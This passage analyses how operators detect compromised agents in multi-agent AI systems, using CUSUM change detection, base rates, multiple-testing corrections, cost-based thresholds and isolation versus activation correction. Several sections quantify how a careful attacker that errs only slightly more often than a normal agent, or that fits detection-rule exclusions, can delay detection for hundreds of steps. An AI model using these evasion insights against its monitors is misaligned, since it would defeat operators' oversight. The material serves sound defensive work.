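*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ steps, so setting h = ln(T) keeps that average at T or more. Once an attack begins, the total rises by D(Q‖P) per step on average and takes about h/D(Q‖P) steps to reach the threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues report that no other rule can achieve a shorter delay in the limit of very rare false alarms.

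The table applies the formula to the attacker from the example and to a much more careful one, which gets 40% of its answers wrong, compared with 33% for a normal agent. The numbers in brackets are closer estimates for an observer who calculates the exact false alarm rate and sets the threshold no higher than necessary.

| Attacker | Divergence per answer | Delay with one false alarm per 10,000 answers | Delay with one per million |
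|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong two-thirds of the time | 0.231 | 40 (30) | 60 (50) |
| Wrong 40% of the time | about 0.01 | 920 (370) | 1,380 (820) |

The formula overstates the delay because the threshold h = ln(T) is higher than necessary. In the first row, a threshold of ln(10,000) produces a false alarm only about once in 98,000 answers. But the formula is nearly right about how much longer detection takes when false alarms are made rarer. Making them 100 times rarer adds ln(100)/D answers to the delay, which is 20 for the conspicuous attacker and about 460 for the careful one. The closer estimates are about 20 and 450. An operator worried only about conspicuous attackers can therefore make false alarms very rare with little added delay, but doing so would give a careful attacker hundreds of extra steps.

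The delays in the second row also assume that the observer designed the rule for the careful attacker. A rule designed for the conspicuous attacker might raise the alarm when the total reaches 11 steps of 0.69 nats, which gives a false alarm about once in 12,000 answers. The careful attacker's answers are still more often right than wrong, so under this rule the total tends to fall and reaches the threshold only by chance, after about 1,200 answers on average. Raising the threshold to 18 steps makes false alarms rarer than once in a million answers, but it increases the delay from 30 answers to 51 for the conspicuous attacker and from about 1,200 to about 22,000 for the careful one.

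Chance can also make the delay in a single run very different from the average. Xie, Zou and colleagues show one simulated run in which the mean of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 steps later, although the average delay for a shift this small is more than 200 steps. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at step 112.

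False alarms vary in the same way. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that when the threshold is high, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, which is determined by its average. If that average, T, is 10,000 steps, a normal agent has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first 1,000 steps and about a 63% chance in its first 10,000.

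### When attackers are rare

The share of flagged agents that are attackers depends on the *base rate*, the share of all agents that are attackers. Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS, their activation-based detector, had a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 4% in one test. The table shows what these rates would mean for a system of 1,000 agents.

| Attackers among 1,000 agents | Attackers flagged | Normal agents flagged | Share of flagged agents who are attackers |
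|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 40 | 19% |
| 200 | 190 | 32 | 86% |
| 500 | 475 | 20 | 96% |

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that an agent is an attacker by 0.95/0.04, or about 24. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 4, so an operator who removed every flagged agent would remove about four normal agents for each attacker.

The last row matches the 96% precision that Xu and colleagues report for the same test. Their figures are consistent only if about half the agents were attackers (between 44% and 57%, allowing for rounding). With the same error rates, precision would be 94% if 40% of agents were attackers, and lower if fewer were. An operator should therefore recalculate precision for its own system rather than rely on the published figure.

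Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms to 58%, so false alarms matter far more than misses.

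Axelsson also considered an operator who would accept 100 false alarms a day. With at most two real intrusions, about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that by then nobody would "bother to care when the alarm goes off". If staff ignore the alarms, attackers get through even when the detector flags them. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that more than two decades later there was still no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate means.

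A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 agents runs another detector on the 49 that the first one flagged. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about nine of the attackers and fewer than two of the normal agents. The share of attackers among the flagged agents rises from 19% to 85%, while the detection rate falls only from 95% to 90%. But two detectors that both look for unusual behaviour may make the same mistakes, such as flagging an honest reviewer whose role is unlike anyone else's.

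### Testing many agents many times

AcMAS checks every agent in every round. With 990 normal agents and a false alarm rate of 4%, it makes about 40 false accusations per round. If its mistakes are independent from one round to the next, it will have flagged a third of the normal agents at least once after ten rounds, and 87% after fifty.

If the detector's mistakes aren't independent, it may flag the same normal agents each time. In the extreme case, it always flags the same 40 normal agents, and no amount of further testing would clear them. An average false alarm rate of 4% could come from either independent or repeated mistakes. The operator should wait for more evidence if the mistakes are independent, but needs a better baseline for those 40 agents if they are flagged every time.

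The standard way to limit false accusations is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false accusation by the number of tests. To keep the chance of flagging any normal agent in a round below 5%, an observer testing 1,000 agents would allow each test a false alarm rate of 0.005%. A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of normal agents among those flagged. To keep this expected share at or below 10%, the observer first calculates a p-value for each agent, which is the probability that a normal agent would look at least as suspicious. It then sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.1k/1,000, and flags the first k agents.

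Either correction makes the observer miss more attackers. Suppose the detector's scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for attackers and normal agents, and the attackers' average is 3.4 standard deviations higher. These assumptions reproduce the 95% and 4%. The table shows the results for one round with 10 attackers among 1,000 agents.

| Aim | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Normal agents flagged | Attackers flagged |
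|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4% | 95% | 40 | 9.5 |
| A tenth of flagged agents are normal | 0.06% | 57% | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| At most a 5% chance of flagging any normal agent | 0.005% | 31% | 0.05 | 3.1 |

Under the second aim, the acceptable false alarm rate depends on the base rate of attackers. With 200 attackers instead of 10, the observer could allow a false alarm rate of 2.6% and catch 93% of them. With the Bonferroni correction, the observer would catch 31% in both cases.

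An observer can catch more attackers by waiting. If it averages each agent's scores over three rounds with independent noise, the strictest threshold in the table catches 98% of attackers, but the attack goes undetected for two extra rounds.

The same trade-off applies to a system that runs continuously. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) uses one CUSUM total for each link in a network to find the link where losses have changed. To keep the average time between false alarms for the whole network at T, it raises each link's threshold from ln(T) to ln[(n + 1)T], where n is the number of links. An observer doing this for 1,000 agents would need about 6.9 more nats of evidence before each alarm. With T at 10,000 steps, the delay given by the formula rises from 40 to about 70 steps for the conspicuous attacker, and from 920 to about 1,610 for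 the careful one.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so monitoring a million agents takes twice as much extra evidence as monitoring a thousand. This makes CUSUM practical for large systems if the baseline is right for every agent. If one agent in a thousand does unusual work that the baseline doesn't cover, that agent's total will keep rising, and a higher threshold will only postpone the false alarm.

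### Setting the threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let π be the base rate, C_F the cost of flagging a normal agent, and C_M the cost of missing an attacker, meaning the loss that flagging it would have prevented. Among many agents, a share πQ(x) are attackers who produce the trace x, and a share (1 − π)P(x) are normal agents who produce it. Flagging everyone who produces x saves πQ(x)C_M and costs (1 − π)P(x)C_F, so the observer should flag them when

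Q(x)/P(x) > [(1 − π)/π] × [C_F/C_M]

This is the likelihood-ratio test from earlier, but the base rate and the harm from each type of error now set its threshold. The table applies the test to nine graded answers, where k wrong answers give a likelihood ratio of 2^(2k − 9).

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio must exceed | Wrong answers needed to flag the agent | Detection rate |
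|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 8 | 14% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 7 | 38% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 5 | 86% |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 65% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 96% |

When attackers are rare and a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, the observer should let most attackers go. Lowering the threshold to detect more than 14% of them would do more harm to normal agents than it prevented. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the observer should flag an agent even when the evidence leaves it much more likely to be innocent than guilty.

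Xu and colleagues chose AcMAS's threshold by maximising F1, which they describe as equivalent to maximising the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For a detector this accurate, the two criteria give the same threshold only when about half the agents are attackers. Maximising the difference means flagging every trace that an attacker is more likely to produce than a normal agent is, which is a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1. If 1% of agents are attackers, that threshold is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

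Their default threshold flags an agent when its score exceeds 0.12. When they lowered it to 0.08, the false alarm rate rose to 12%, and when they raised it to 0.16, the miss rate rose to 15%. With 10 attackers among 1,000 agents, moving from 0.12 to 0.16 would miss about one more attacker and spare at most about 50 normal agents a false alarm. That would be worth considering if a false alarm means shutting an agent down, but much less so if it means a quick second look.

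Few operators know the base rate, but a rough guess may be enough. If the true rate is ten times higher or lower than the operator believes, the threshold is wrong by ln(10), or about 2.3 nats. An observer can gather that much evidence from 10 answers against the conspicuous attacker, but needs about 230 against the careful one. The rule also treats π and Q as fixed, which is a larger problem because attackers who know the threshold can adapt to it.

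*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a rule for an agent that may turn at any time, accounting for both the base rate and the penalty for delay. Suppose the agent has a small probability ρ of turning at each step. Each step of undetected attack adds a penalty of 1, and a false alarm adds a penalty of λ. The best rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that the agent has turned reaches a fixed level, which depends on λ, ρ and the two distributions.

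The observer updates this probability in two stages. First, the observer accounts for the chance that the agent has turned since the last step, which raises a probability of 10% to 10.9% if ρ is 1%. The observer then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new observation. In the running example, a wrong answer doubles the odds and raises the probability to about 20%, while a right answer halves them and lowers it to about 6%.

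The paper also simulates this rule on a signal whose average shifts by one standard deviation, a conspicuous change of 0.5 nats per step. Between the lowest and highest thresholds tested, the share of alarms that were false, meaning raised before the change, fell from 12% to about 6 in a million, a factor of more than 20,000. The average delay only quadrupled, from about 7 steps to about 28.

### What happens to a flagged agent

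The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Many defences isolate a flagged agent by blocking its messages or removing it. This stops an attacker, but the system also loses the work the agent was doing, which matters most when no other agent can do it.

Xu and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. They used five specialised agents to pick out the names in the question, find documents, select evidence, reason, and write the answer. In one of their examples, the agent that looks up an author's birthplace has a false entry in its memory. Isolating that agent stops the false birthplace from spreading but leaves no agent to supply the true one.

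AcMAS corrects a flagged agent instead of isolating it. It moves the agent's last-layer activation towards the average from normal runs, then has the model rewrite its response. The further the activation is from normal, the more AcMAS moves it. The table compares results on HotPotQA with some agents under attack.

| Defence | Response to a flagged agent | Tasks completed | Answers exactly right |
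|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | not given | 4.4% |
| BlindGuard | Isolation | 66% | 33.2% |
| G-Safeguard | Isolation | 68% | 35.5% |
| AcMAS | Correction | 96% | 61.9% |

Without any attack, the agents answered 62.1% of questions exactly right. The last column is more useful than task completion, because a task counts as completed if the system gives any final answer, even a wrong one. Isolation was still much better than no defence.

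G-Safeguard (68% completion) and AcMAS (96%) differ both in which agents they flag and in how they respond to them. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector and changed only the response. Completion was 98% with correction and 68% with isolation, so the response seems to explain most of the gap. But isolation with AcMAS's detector gave the same 68% as G-Safeguard, even though AcMAS flags only 5% of normal agents on this task and G-Safeguard flags 25%. If isolating normal agents did much damage, completion should have been higher with AcMAS's detector. Most of the loss may therefore come from isolating compromised agents, in which case the experiment doesn't show how much isolating a normal agent reduces completion.

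The near-perfect recovery after correction is also puzzling, because at full strength the formula replaces the agent's activation with the average from normal runs, which contains almost nothing about the current question. This suggests that most corrections were partial, or that the models could already answer correctly and needed only a small shift away from the false information.

Even so, a rough calculation shows how much the response can change the threshold. Assume that an undetected attack ruins one task and that isolating any agent, guilty or innocent, loses 0.28 of a task, the difference between 96% and 68%, so isolating an attacker saves 0.72 of a task. Assume also that correcting an agent loses only 0.02 of a task. With a base rate of 1% and the same normally distributed scores as before, the best thresholds are as follows.

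| Response | Likelihood ratio must exceed | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 38 | 0.3% | 73% |
| Correction | 2 | 2.8% | 93% |

An operator who can correct agents with little overhead should flag ten times as many normal agents as an operator who relies on isolation, and will catch most of the attackers that the other would have to let through. In AcMAS, each correction adds about 12% to a model's response time, so even a few hundred unnecessary corrections might add little delay.

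Correction suits an honest agent that has absorbed false information, because its goal is still to do its job. An agent that follows a harmful policy stays in the system after a correction, with access to its tools, and can try again, so the correction has to work every time. If a single action could do irreversible harm, isolation may be the better response despite the lost work. An operator could also start with a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding back an agent's tool calls until a second test, and isolate the agent only if the evidence against it grows.

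### False alarms in a working security centre

Company networks provide measurements from a detection system in daily use. The agents there are ordinary programs and the people using them, and the observers are detection rules that raise an alert when recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how engineers maintain such rules, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day:

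- 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day.
- 27% were attempted attacks that didn't compromise anything.
- 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason.

The share of false alarms depends on what counts as one. If only successful attacks count as real, 9,999 of every 10,000 alerts were false. But failed attempts also come from attackers, and if they count too, more than a quarter of the alerts were correct. In the 49%, the rules matched the behaviour they were written to find, but people with good reasons behave that way too. More accurate matching wouldn't have helped, because the observer would need to know why somebody ran the program, and the log doesn't record that. These figures are shares of alerts, so they don't give the false alarm rate α, which also depends on the number of harmless events that raised no alert.

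One response is to accept the false alarms and have people check them. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) recommends this for a detector of malicious commands, which produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They attributed this to the base rate and argued against a stricter threshold because it would miss more attacks. The cost rule supports them if checking an alert takes little effort and a miss does great harm. But at one minute per alert, the centre that Yang and colleagues studied would need 50 people working eight-hour shifts on its quietest days and about 280 on its busiest. Beyond some number of alerts, each new one takes attention away from the others, so C_F must include more than the minute spent checking it.

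*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also rejects acting on every signal, which is expensive when few users are hackers, and ignoring every signal, which makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. Other researchers rank the alerts so that analysts see the most serious first. Ranking doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, but analysts spend their limited time on the alerts most likely to matter.

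Engineers can also add exclusions, which stop a rule from raising an alert on activity they believe is legitimate. An exclusion removes a whole class of false alarms, whereas a higher threshold makes every kind of attack harder to detect. But an attacker can avoid triggering the rule by making its activity fit the exclusion. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so an exclusion written for one harmless program can still hide activity after engineers have forgotten why they added it.
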